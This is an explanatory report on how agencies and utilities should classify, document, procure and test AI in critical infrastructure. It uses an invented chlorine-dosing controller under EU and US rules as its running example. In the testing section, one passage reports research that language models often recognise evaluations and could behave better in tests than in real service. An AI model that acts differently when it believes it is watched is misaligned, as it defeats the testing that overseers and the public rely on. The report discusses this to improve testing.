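The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems by the job their maker intends them to do. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and its second point covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act binds city governments and private utilities as well as national agencies, so it would cover a European version of the invented plant. But the second point does not name air traffic control or sewage treatment.

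As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The chlorine controller clearly fits. But a recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes safety components of infrastructure as things that protect it or the public but aren't necessary for the system to work, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. A utility could argue that its plant needs the controller to work, so the controller isn't a safety component. The Act would then cover an alarm that monitors the controller, but not the controller itself. EU courts don't let a recital override an article, so this argument should fail, but a supplier might still try it.

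The Act exempts military, defence and national security uses, and the same recital leaves out components used only for cybersecurity. A listed system is also excluded if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision's outcome. To qualify, it must do one of a few limited jobs, such as performing a narrow procedural task, preparing for an assessment, or improving work a person has already finished. The supplier makes this judgment itself and must document it before the system goes on the market.

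These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A European utility that switches on an AI dosing system next spring will therefore have none of these duties at launch. The Act as adopted covers systems already in service only if their design later changes significantly, which, combined with the delay, rewards suppliers who launch early. Public authorities, however, must bring their existing systems into line by August 2030.

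### Advice that staff nearly always follow

At the wastewater plant in Pima County, operators accept nearly 100% of the AI's chlorine recommendations. If a federal agency ran that plant, would the recommendations be a principal basis for the dose?

One can reasonably argue that they would not. A footnote in M-25-21 explains that AI can be part of a decision process in a listed category without its output being a principal basis for the decision. On this reading, the operators make the decision because they have training, instruments and the authority to refuse, and the AI contributes one input. This reading also keeps the category manageable. If every forecast on an operator's screen counted, agencies would have to write impact assessments even for weather forecasts.

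The opposing argument is that "a principal basis" can be one of several, so the AI and the operator's judgment can both qualify. Under the memorandum, AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, and the memorandum's account of AI risk includes AI that "merely informs" a decision. If a different recommendation would nearly always have produced a different dose, the recommendation largely determines the dose, even if the job descriptions imply that the operator does.

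The second reading fits the text better. Every advisory tool has a person who formally decides, so if that were enough to exclude a tool, the sentence about human oversight would mean very little. But the footnote has to mean something too, so some advisory tools must be excluded.

The acceptance rate is a poor way to tell whether staff are really checking a system's recommendations. Suppose two crews each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are bad. One crew rejects all 20 and accepts the rest, for an acceptance rate of 98%. The other rejects only five of the bad ones and accepts everything else, for a rate of 99.5%. The rates differ by only 1.5 percentage points, even though the second crew let 15 bad recommendations through. An agency that wants to argue that its staff are a real check needs to know how often they reject bad recommendations.

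Reservoir forecasting shows why it matters how heavily operators rely on an AI system. Yachnin's *Reclamation taps AI in bid to improve water forecasts* (2025) reported that a company called Upstream Tech had signed a $680,000 contract for a pilot of AI forecasts for Western reservoirs. Upstream Tech's *Integrating and evaluating AI forecasts for Bureau of Reclamation* (2026) lists flood control and power generation among the operations that the forecasts are meant to serve. The Interior Department's statement that it has no high-impact AI is easy to defend if engineers weigh these forecasts against others, but it would be much harder to defend if they began setting dam releases by the AI forecast alone.

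Some critics would drop the phrase. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that "Is it part of the decision-making process?" would be a much easier line to apply. New York's utility regulator uses a similar test. It ordered utilities to file "a complete inventory" of their AI uses, Utility Dive reported, and its definition of AI includes systems that make predictions or recommendations. A line this broad works well for an inventory, where an entry takes an hour to write, but it would create a lot of work if every system it covered needed a full disclosure.

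### A shorter procedure

An agency that wants to decide sensibly, whichever law binds it, can start from what happens when the system fails.

1. Assume that the AI's output is wrong, or stops, for as long as staff might plausibly take to notice. If nobody could get hurt and no essential service would stop, an ordinary inventory entry is enough.
2. If somebody could get hurt or a service could stop, and the AI acts by itself, with or without a supervisor, publish a full disclosure.
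3. If the AI only gives advice, ask whether staff have the time and the separate information to catch a bad recommendation, and whether a test has shown that they do catch them. Publish a full disclosure unless both answers are yes.
4. If the agency decides against a full disclosure, publish the reason in a few sentences with the name of the official responsible. Decide again when the AI gets a new task or the staff around it shrinks.

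Step 1 excludes the chatbot that answers billing questions. Step 2 requires a disclosure for the controller at the hypothetical plant, because underdosed water can reach the first customer 45 minutes after a sensor drifts. The reservoir forecasts go on to step 3, where the Bureau of Reclamation would have to find out whether its engineers would notice a badly wrong forecast the day before a flood.

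## Describing the system, and getting the facts from its supplier

Once the hypothetical water utility decides that its chlorine controller needs a full disclosure, it has to describe the controller, and it probably can't do that alone. Its engineers understand the pumps and pipes, but the company that sold the software knows what data it trained the model on, what it changed in the last update and which conditions make the model go wrong.

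### What a model card covers

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019), most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They suggested describing a model in a page or two under nine headings: basic details such as the maker and version, intended use, factors that affect performance, performance measures, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats.

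Mitchell and colleagues worried mainly that developers reported a single average, which can hide bad results for some people or in some conditions. They wanted developers to report results separately for each factor that matters. They were thinking mostly of groups of people, but their factors also include instruments and the environment, so the idea suits a water plant quite well. Suppose a dosing model misses the right chlorine dose by 0.04 milligrams per litre on 350 ordinary days and by 0.28 on 15 stormy ones. Its average error is 0.05, which looks excellent, although the error is seven times larger on the days when the water is dirtiest.

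Even a complete and honest model card would leave out much of what makes an operational system dangerous. Two utilities that buy the same dosing model would get the same model card, even if one displays the model's recommendations on a screen and the other connects the model directly to the pump.

AI companies also publish documents that they call system cards, for chatbots and similar products. These cover the product as the company sells it, including the filters and instructions around the model. The company can't describe a pump it has never seen, so an agency that puts AI into an operational role has to write its own system card. The card should add:

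- the AI's place in the control process, meaning what it reads, what it sends commands to, and whether a person approves them
- what it can change and within what limits, and whether separate equipment enforces those limits
- the data feeds it depends on, and how old a reading can be before the system rejects it
- the version in use and the date it last changed
- the supplier, along with the maker of any model that the supplier itself bought in
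- known limitations, stated as conditions that an operator would recognise
- the conditions of use, outside which staff should switch the AI off

The limits deserve the most care. A card that gives only the maximum dose doesn't show whether the AI has learned to stay below it or the pump's own controller enforces it. An AI that has only learned the limit may still exceed it in an unfamiliar situation, but it can't exceed a limit the controller enforces, however wrong it is.

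### A card for the invented plant

All the entries below are made up. The last column shows who would have to supply each fact.

| Item | Entry | Who has the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Sets the chlorine dose for 400,000 customers every five minutes, in a closed loop | Utility |
| Place in the control process | Reads sensors and sends a dose to the pump controller; has no connection to filters or valves | Utility |
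| Limits | 1.5 to 3.5 milligrams per litre, and no change above 0.2 per setting; the pump controller enforces both | Utility |
| Data feeds | Flow, temperature, acidity, cloudiness and remaining chlorine; rejects readings over two minutes old | Both |
| Version | 4.1, installed on 3 March; does not learn while running | Supplier |
| Supplier | The company that sold the software, and a second company that made its forecasting model | Supplier |
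| Training and test data | Records from this plant for two years, both dry | Both |
| Known limitations | Tends to underdose when cloudiness rises quickly | Supplier |
| Conditions of use | Water between 4 and 26°C, and cloudiness below a stated level; otherwise operators set the dose | Both |

The utility could complete only three of the nine lines without the supplier. A full card would also link to the test results and the fallback procedure.

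An outsider can already use this half page to estimate how quickly the AI could underdose the water. If the usual dose is 2.5 milligrams per litre, the AI could lower it to the floor of 1.5 in five changes, or about 25 minutes. The first underdosed water takes 45 minutes to reach a customer, so the limit on each change allows some time to respond, but not a lot. The customers' safety then depends on whether 1.5 is enough. Chlorine works more slowly in cold water, so the state's drinking-water inspector would want to see that calculated for January.

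The line on known limitations also makes the two dry years of data look more worrying, because heavy rain makes river water turn cloudy quickly.

### How much developers write down

A utility that asks its supplier for these facts may find that the supplier never recorded them. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) studied Hugging Face, a large website where developers share models. About 44% of the roughly 75,000 models had a model card, a page documenting the model, though those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. Of the cards, 74% had something in the section on training, but only 17% had anything on limitations and 15% on evaluation, the two sections an operator needs most.

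Many of those developers are hobbyists or students with no obligation to document their work. Large companies might be expected to do better, and some do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, models and the models' use. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before, but the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, so the fall doesn't mean that every company became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, so a company can evidently disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business.

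The gap between the model and the system also appears in software agents, AI products that carry out tasks by themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 agents and found that only four had a published safety document about the agent itself rather than the model inside it.

None of these studies sampled industrial control software, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count for it. A water utility is also in a stronger position than someone downloading a free model, because it is about to pay the supplier a lot of money and can withhold payment until it has the documents.

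### What federal buyers must obtain

Two OMB memoranda govern what US federal agencies must get from AI suppliers. OMB's director, Vought (2025), set the general rules in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22). It covers contracts that agencies have put out to bid since about the start of October 2025, and older contracts when agencies renew them.

Before anyone bids, it requires the agency to judge initially whether the AI is likely to have high-impact uses. When practicable, the agency discloses this in the solicitation, the document that invites bids. The agency should also require suppliers to provide enough information to complete an impact assessment. Many solicitations are public, so a careful reader could learn that an agency plans a high-impact system before the system exists.

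A footnote in the memorandum misquotes the test for high-impact AI as "the primary basis" for a decision, instead of "a principal basis". A contracting officer who relies on this narrower wording might never ask the supplier for the documents.

M-25-22 is strongest on testing. The contract must give the agency the time and access to evaluate the system on data of the agency's choosing that resembles live data and that the supplier has not seen. If the supplier does the testing instead, it must hand over results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. The memorandum is weaker on changes to the system. It encourages agencies to make suppliers meet performance standards before installing a new version, and only asks agencies to consider requiring notice of new features.

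The second memorandum, M-26-04, covers large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In it, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, carries out an executive order against "woke AI", so its purpose is to keep models truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must request at least four things from a supplier:

- an acceptable use policy
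- model, system "and/or" data cards
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report bad outputs

An agency can ask for more, such as bias test results or details of any changes a reseller has made to the model. It should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the learned numbers inside a model. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The word "or" lets a supplier provide a model card and nothing about the system. M-26-04 is also of little use for machinery. The controller at the hypothetical plant predicts a chlorine dose from sensor readings and is not a language model, so the memorandum would apply only if the federal agency buying the controller chose to apply it.

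The Department of Energy has gone further than it had to. Its instruction to contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), requires solicitations to state the AI's "operational boundaries" and minimum accuracy. The department's standard contract clause requires the supplier to document known limitations and failure modes and to give advance written notice of changes likely to affect safety. If the supplier doesn't comply and doesn't fix the problem, the department can withhold payment or suspend parts of the system.

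Those terms would produce much of a good system card. But they apply only where AI is a "predominant function" of the purchase, so they might not cover a dosing model bought as a small part of a plant refurbishment. They also don't yet apply to the management and operating contracts under which companies run the department's national laboratories. And the clause requires the supplier to acknowledge that AI outputs are "advisory only", which makes sense for a chatbot but would be false for any system in a closed loop.

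### What agencies receive and what they publish

None of these documents has to reach the public. Under Vought's M-25-22, a contract must not stop an agency from "internally disclosing" how the supplier tests its system or what the tests found, but it can forbid the agency to publish those results. M-26-04 requires agencies to request cards but not to post them, and under the Energy Department's clause, everything goes to the government.

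An agency such as the FAA could hold a supplier's complete test record while its public fact sheet contained no results. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, gives the example of the Labor Department, which has created an AI impact assessment form but does not appear to have published an assessment. Langevin also notes that the 2024 rules required public notice in plain language, while the current rules only encourage agencies to consult the public.

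An agency can even agree to a contract that removes its duty to disclose. In M-25-21, OMB tells agencies to release their AI code as open-source software where practicable, with several exceptions, including when a contractual obligation prevents it. An agency can create that exception itself by accepting the supplier's usual confidentiality terms without much thought.

An agency needs some information from its supplier that it has good reasons to keep private. But federal rules settle only what the agency receives, so the contract and an official's discretion determine whether anyone outside the agency sees a supplier's list of failure modes.

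### Three sets of terms

The memoranda bind agencies but not the companies that supply them. Perkins Coie's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that federal purchasing regulations would have to change before such directives bound contractors directly. Until then, suppliers must provide what their contracts require.

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies buy from, spent most of 2026 writing a standard AI clause. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered contracts for AI capabilities in general. By June GSA had narrowed it to language models. The final version, which took effect on 19 October, applies only where a language model is a material feature of the purchase, according to a law firm's summary, Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI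 Contract Clause* (2026). The first draft would have covered a federal version of the chlorine controller, but the final clause would not.

In 2025, a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission revised a set of model contractual clauses for European public buyers. The fuller of the two versions follows the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Because the clauses are voluntary, a city can use them to put the Act's duties into a contract now, without waiting for the postponed deadline of December 2027.

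The best starting point for a city in the United States is probably the AI FactSheet from the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that San José launched in 2023. The supplier fills in this form with information about the system, including its training data, its inputs and outputs, its update procedure, and the conditions in which it works well and badly.

| | GSA clause | EU model clauses, high-risk version | GovAI Coalition fact sheet |
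|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding in contracts that include it | Voluntary, but binding once in a contract | A form, binding only if the contract makes it so |
| Would suit the chlorine controller | No | Yes | Yes |
| Documents | Documentation and testing methods related to political bias, on request | Technical documentation and instructions for use | The completed form |
| Changes | Notice within seven days if a major change makes the model worse | Updated documents after a substantial modification | A description of how the supplier makes updates |
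| Checks by the buyer | Government can test the model and suspend its use | Audits | None in the form itself |
| Publication | No duty in the published summaries | Provision for AI registers, but intellectual property left to the main contract | San José posts completed forms |

The entry on notice comes from *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). A seven-day wait for notice may be acceptable for an office chatbot, but a closed-loop system at the invented plant would choose 2,016 doses in that time. A utility should therefore insist on notice before a change, as the Energy Department does.

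GSA's clause also protects information that reveals how the government works through its use of the model. This is a reasonable protection against suppliers who might exploit such records. It probably also means outsiders can't expect a supplier to explain how an agency uses its product, so the agency has to do so.

The fact sheet is the best of the three for describing an operational system, though it is the weakest legally. It asks about the conditions in which the system works well or badly, which produces answers an operator can use, and a small town can send it to a supplier right away. The EU clauses give the buyer more power to check those answers. A utility could sensibly attach the fact sheet to a contract with audit rights like those in the EU clauses.

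### The suppliers' case for secrecy

Suppliers have real reasons to resist disclosure. A company may have spent years learning which combination of readings predicts the right dose, and a rival who got that knowledge for free could charge less. If public contracts require companies to reveal their secrets, some will stop bidding, and the public will get worse software or pay more for it. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still thinks that parts of GSA's final clause could keep technology companies out of the government market (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

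Companies made this argument throughout GSA's drafting, with considerable success. The June draft exempted trade secrets from the duty to provide documentation, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the draft's protection for contractors' intellectual property and asked GSA to narrow the government's rights further.

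Another difficulty is that the company selling the system often didn't make the model. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June draft's duties extended along the whole supply chain, to developers who might have no part in the main contract. Nvidia argued that obligations should follow the government's data instead, and the final clause applies only to subcontractors who handle that data. This is fair to a developer who released a model for free and doesn't know who is using it. But the developer may be the only one who knows what the model was trained on, and it may now have no obligations to the agency if it never handles the agency's data.

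The best reply to the secrecy argument is that an agency can publish a system's performance and limits without publishing how it works. Pump manufacturers print a pump's maximum flow and pressure on its data sheet, and no competitor can build the pump from those figures. Similarly, nobody could rebuild the dosing model from the card above. The city of Amsterdam's standard contract terms, from which the EU clauses developed, similarly distinguish information about an algorithm's purpose, data and development from technical information such as source code.

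The reply doesn't settle every case. A list of failure modes can hurt a company even if it contains no secrets, because rivals will quote it to customers. But that harm comes from having a product with those failures, and the people drinking the water have a stronger claim to know about them. Training data is a harder case, because a supplier that used other utilities' records under promises of confidentiality can't name those utilities. It could still state how many plants there were, in what climates and over how many years, which is most of what a reader needs.

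Some disclosure failures blamed on trade secrecy begin with the agency. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Brauneis and Goodman sent 42 public records requests to agencies in 23 states about six kinds of prediction software. They learned very little about how most of the software worked. Contractors' claims of secrecy were one of three main obstacles. The other two were that agencies had not created suitable records and had not insisted on their right to disclose the records they had.

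### Settling publication before the award

The utility should settle what the supplier will disclose before it signs the contract, while several companies still want the sale. Once the utility has trained its staff and connected its sensors, the supplier can refuse almost any request without losing the customer.

Agencies also have a legal reason to settle early what they will publish. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that information a company gives a federal agency is confidential, and can be withheld from people who request it, at least when the company normally keeps it private and provided it under an assurance of privacy. If the contract states that the agency will publish certain items, the supplier can hardly claim such an assurance for them. Without that wording, an official has to guess whether the information is confidential,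 and most will sensibly withhold it because federal employees can face criminal penalties for revealing trade secrets without authorization. The invented utility would be governed by state law, which varies, but a written agreement should help there too.

The invented utility could include wording like this in its call for bids, after a local lawyer has checked it:

> The utility may publish the completed system card in Schedule A and the supplier's summary of test results before the system first controls live operations. The supplier consents to this now and will not mark either document confidential. In Schedule B, the supplier will list each item it considers a trade secret, give its reason, and provide a summary that the utility may publish. The supplier will correct Schedule A at least 14 days before installing a new version. The utility need not pay for a version whose card is incomplete.

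Putting the blank card in the call for bids lets companies include the cost of disclosure in their prices, and lets the utility compare what each is willing to reveal. Schedule B makes the supplier defend each confidential item separately, so it can't simply stamp "confidential" on every page. The 14 days give the utility time to read the new card before the new software starts setting doses. The final contract should let an urgent safety fix go in immediately, with the corrected card to follow within a day or so.

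A supplier may still refuse. If no other company makes a suitable product, the utility might have to accept the refusal for some lines of the card. It should then publish those lines with the words "the supplier declined to disclose this", so that the council and the inspector know which information to press for.

### Whether anyone uses or enforces such terms

Some evidence shows that agencies adopt these clauses, but almost none shows that they enforce them. M-26-04 gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, and the Energy Department issued its clause on 8 May. GSA planned to add its clause on 6 November to the catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies across the government buy from, so the clause should spread quickly. San José's published fact sheets, including one for software that gives buses priority at traffic signals, show that at least some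 suppliers will complete a public form about an operational system. Nobody seems to keep a public count of contracts that use the EU clauses.

No agency has publicly reported withholding a payment or suspending a model under the Energy Department's clause or GSA's. Both clauses are new, so this is weak evidence that they don't work. The record of earlier federal AI rules is more discouraging. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions that key federal AI laws and orders required of agencies.

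Any enforcement would also be hard for outsiders to see, because an agency usually withholds a payment by private letter and the supplier has good reason not to mention it. A duty to publish a card is much easier to check, since a reporter or council member can look for the card on the utility's website the day the system goes live.

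## Testing for failures and publishing the results

The system card for the invented water plant warns that the AI tends to underdose when cloudiness rises quickly. Testers could discover this only by trying the AI on water that quickly turned cloudy. A test finds only the kinds of failure that the testers thought to look for, so they should work out how the system could fail before measuring how often it does.

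### Finding the failures

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts with a plant's components. Engineers list every part, each way it can fail, and what each failure would do to the plant. For example, a sensor can go dead, drift or stick, and a pump can stop or run too fast. Engineers have used the method for decades, and it is good at showing where a plant needs a spare.

FMEA is much weaker on accidents in which every part works. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose engines had to shut down on landing. When its legs unfolded, the touchdown sensors sent false signals, as such sensors normally do. The software treated the signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground. No part had broken, but nobody had told the software's designers to expect the signals.

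The handbook teaches *system-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, which works down from the commands that a controller gives. Analysts first name the outcomes they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of what controls what and what information comes back, and ask when each command would be dangerous. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

- the controller doesn't give it when it is needed
- the controller gives it when it does harm
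- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it lasts too long or stops too soon

Every entry must state the circumstances that make a command dangerous, because designers would never have included one that was always dangerous. The analysts also assume the worst case, so they can't remove an entry just because a safeguard exists.

The AI at the invented plant gives only one command, which is to set the chlorine dose. The table applies STPA to it.

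| Unsafe command | How it could happen | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Sets a low dose when the water needs more | The chlorine sensor sticks on a high reading. Each reading carries the current time, so the rule against data over two minutes old doesn't catch it | Freeze the sensor's signal and watch the dose |
| Sets a low dose when the water needs more | Heavy rain brings water unlike anything in the two dry years of training data | Feed in records of past storms |
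| Raises the dose too late | A relay computer delays readings by 20 minutes and stamps them with the time it forwards them, so stale data looks new | Delay the readings but give them new time stamps |
| Leaves an old dose in place too long | The AI loses its link to the pump controller, and the pump carries on with the last dose | Disconnect the link |

The analysis also reveals a danger that a list of faulty parts would probably miss. The pump controller blocks any change above 0.2 milligrams per litre, which stops a faulty AI from cutting the dose quickly. But if the AI correctly tries to raise the dose from 2.5 to 3.5 when a storm arrives, the same limit spreads the increase over five settings, or about 25 minutes. Underdosed water then leaves the plant even though every part is working as designed. The utility could fix this cheaply by letting the dose rise faster than it falls.

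Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. They advocate the method, so their account may overstate its advantages. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely each cause is, and analysts still have to think of possibilities such as the relay computer having the wrong clock. A utility could sensibly use STPA for the AI and keep FMEA for the pumps and sensors.

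### From simulation to live use

A careful agency tests a system first in simulation, then on replays of past events, then in shadow running, and finally in limited live use. Each stage is more realistic than the one before, and only live use can hurt anyone.

Engineers can try things in a simulation that they could never try on a real city. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) describes a test bed in which the AI makes a decision every five minutes, as it does at the invented plant. Each run covers three days, or 864 rounds of decisions. The AI receives chlorine readings from 17 points and flow readings from two pipes, and can inject chlorine at five stations. Demand changes with the hour and season, and contamination sometimes enters the network. The researchers score the AI on infection risk, breaches of chlorine limits, the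 amount of chlorine used, how evenly chlorine reaches different areas, and how smoothly the injections change.

A good score in the simulator would be encouraging, but it would apply only to one network with a fixed layout and to the simulator's version of water chemistry. Simulators can also mislead in unexpected ways. Leveson and Thomas describe a university flight simulator whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The software omitted the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, and without that cue, pilots braked harder and for longer.

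Replay uses real records, including storms and sensor noise. But those records show what happened after the operators' doses, not the AI's. If the AI would have chosen 2.1 milligrams per litre where an operator chose 2.8, the records don't contain the chlorine reading that the lower dose would have produced. Engineers can calculate that reading, but then they are relying on a simulation again.

Shadow running, with operators still setting the dose, can reveal faults in the live connections, such as the relay computer's wrong time stamps. It also lets engineers compare the AI with the operators on the same water. But once the AI is in control, its next chlorine reading depends partly on its last dose, so a small error can grow or make the dose swing up and down. Shadow running can't show this because the operators keep correcting the water.

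Limited live use fills that gap. The utility might let the AI set doses between 2.3 and 2.7 for a few hours a day, with an operator watching. Because people drink the water, the utility should publish its disclosure before this stage begins.

US federal rules are looser on this point. OMB exempts pilot programs from the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, including testing before deployment, if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable and let people opt out "when possible", though people can rarely opt out of a system that helps run their water supply. Some exemption makes sense, because a pilot is a kind of test. But OMB's memorandum doesn't define "limited", so an agency could expose many people to a barely tested system.

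The stages also test different things. *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), from the UK government's digital office (CDDO), distinguishes evaluating a model from testing the whole system around it, and recommends both. Simulation and replay mostly evaluate the model the agency bought. Only the later stages properly test the sensors, network and pump, so an agency that stops after replay has not fully tested the system it will run.

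AI built on language models is harder to test because the model may recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one random transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test transcript as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have become much more capable since. A model that can recognise a test could behave better in it than in service, although it won't necessarily do so.

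This hardly matters for the chlorine controller, which only turns sensor readings into a dose. It would matter for a tool that reads fault reports and recommends which power line to shut off. Shadow running is the best check for such a tool, because the inputs are real and contain few clues that could suggest a test. Staged emergencies are the tests an agency most needs, but they are also the easiest to recognise.

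### How much a clean run proves

If the AI at the hypothetical plant has run for a while without producing a bad setting, how high could its true failure rate still be?

Let *p* be the chance that any one setting is bad, and assume for now that the settings are independent of one another. The chance that one setting is good is 1 − *p*, so the chance of *n* good settings in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

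(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were any higher, the run would have contained at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

A run of 3,000 settings with no bad ones takes about ten days and gives an upper bound of 3/3,000, or one bad setting in 1,000. The plant makes 105,120 settings a year, so it could still make about 105 bad ones in that time.

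| Length of clean run | Settings | Bad settings a year that it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| About ten days | 3,000 | 105 |
| 90 days | 25,920 | 12 |
| One year | 105,120 | 3 |
| Three years | 315,360 | 1 |

To support a claim of fewer than one bad setting a year, the utility needs about 315,000 settings without a bad one, which takes three years. The test would take three years however often the plant set its dose, because a plant that set it every minute would collect trials five times as fast but would also have five times as many chances to fail each year.

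Hardly any utility will wait three years, and the software would change in the meantime. The US Department of Defense's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025), on testing AI-enabled systems, warns that rapid changes to a system make it harder to generalise from particular tests. If the supplier replaces version 4.1 with version 4.2 after eight months, those months count only partly towards the new version, and it is hard to say how much.

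Simulation can shorten testing, but it only bounds how often the AI fails in the simulator. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator of en route air traffic over England and Wales that runs up to 200 times faster than real time. At that speed, three years of chlorine settings would take five and a half days. The bound wouldn't cover anything the simulator leaves out, such as the brake cue in the flight simulator, and running it for longer wouldn't help.

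### Why the settings are not independent

The assumption of independence is badly wrong for a water plant. The settings at 12:00 and 12:05 use the same sensors on nearly the same water, so if one is good, the other almost certainly is too. Ten dry days are closer to ten trials than to 3,000. With *n* = 10, the equation gives an upper bound of 26%, so there could still be at least one bad setting on about 95 days a year, and dozens on any of those days. Even ten may be too many, because days of the same mild weather are much alike.

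Correlation also explains how confident estimates can be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas recount that a manufacturer of aircraft batteries had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Such a calculation can be correct for the conditions it covers but almost useless for predicting failures under other conditions.

Targeted stress tests help because they concentrate trials where failures are likely. Suppose the plant gets 15 day-long storms a year. Three years of ordinary running would include only 45. If the utility instead replays 300 different storms and the AI handles them all, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1% per storm. At 15 storms a year, that is at most about one failure every seven years. The utility would learn more about storm failures from these 300 well-chosen trials than from 315,000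 ordinary settings.

The utility's own archive might hold 60 of the 300 storms it would need. Plants on similar rivers might supply some more, and engineers could simulate the rest. If they made the simulated storms by slightly altering the same ten real ones, the number of independent trials would be closer to ten. A stress test also covers only the danger it is designed for, so the utility needs a separate test for each danger listed in its failure analysis.

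Engineers learn nothing new from repeating an identical test if the software always responds to the same inputs in the same way. To test how it handles a stuck sensor, they should hold the sensor's reading at high, normal and low values, by day and by night, in warm and cold water.

### A test based on the exam for human controllers

Project Bluebird, a British research partnership, is developing AI agents to direct aircraft. Its partners are the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic services. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes how the project assesses its agents with exercises from the basic course that human trainees take.

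An agent handles three 30-minute simulated sessions while an instructor watches. For each session, the instructor writes a report and scores every competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". An assessor then grades each competency as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the agent passes only if all of them are satisfactory. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) lists safety, planning, coordination and interpretability as areas the assessment covers.

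Other agencies could copy two features of this design. An agent has to pass everything, so smooth planning can't make up for letting aircraft get too close, as it could if the assessor averaged the scores. The exam also measures the AI against a standard the public already accepts for people, though it leaves out some parts of the human course.

But three sessions are very few. If an agent got through all three without a serious error, the equation (1 − *p*)³ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 63% on its failure rate, so it could still fail more than half the time. Examiners can pass a person on such a short test because they know how people who do well in exercises tend to perform later, and because the trainee has more supervised training ahead. Nobody has that kind of experience with AI agents yet, so the exam is poor evidence of how often an agent fails, even though it is good evidence of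 what the agent can do.

Project Bluebird doesn't appear to treat the exam as enough. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) addresses how to establish that the simulator itself is accurate, and lists a live shadow trial in one sector of airspace among the project's aims. That trial had not taken place as of January.

### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation regulators have probably done the most detailed work on what evidence machine learning should require. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its guidance in March 2024. The guidance is for companies seeking approval for aviation products, but a water utility could use most of it.

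The applicant first defines the *operational design domain*, which is the range of conditions in which the model has to work, including how one condition changes the limits on another. At the invented plant, for example, the AI might handle cloudy water in July but not in January, when chlorine works more slowly. Developers then need separate data sets for training the model, choosing between versions and running the final test. In safety-related uses, the test set must share no data points with the others and should ideally come from real operations. If the developers change the model after seeing the test results, they may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the model.

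The applicant also has to test *stability* and *robustness*. A model is stable if small changes in its inputs, such as those from a noisy sensor, don't cause large changes in its output. Robustness tests use bad weather, extreme values, data from outside the model's domain, and inputs designed to make the model fail.

EASA doesn't accept systems that keep learning while in service, because the system in use would no longer be the one that passed the test. The FAA distinguishes learned AI from learning AI for similar reasons. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency as saying that learning systems may need new regulations, such as "recurrent certification". The FAA also wants to gain experience with AI in experimental aircraft before considering it for scheduled passenger flights.

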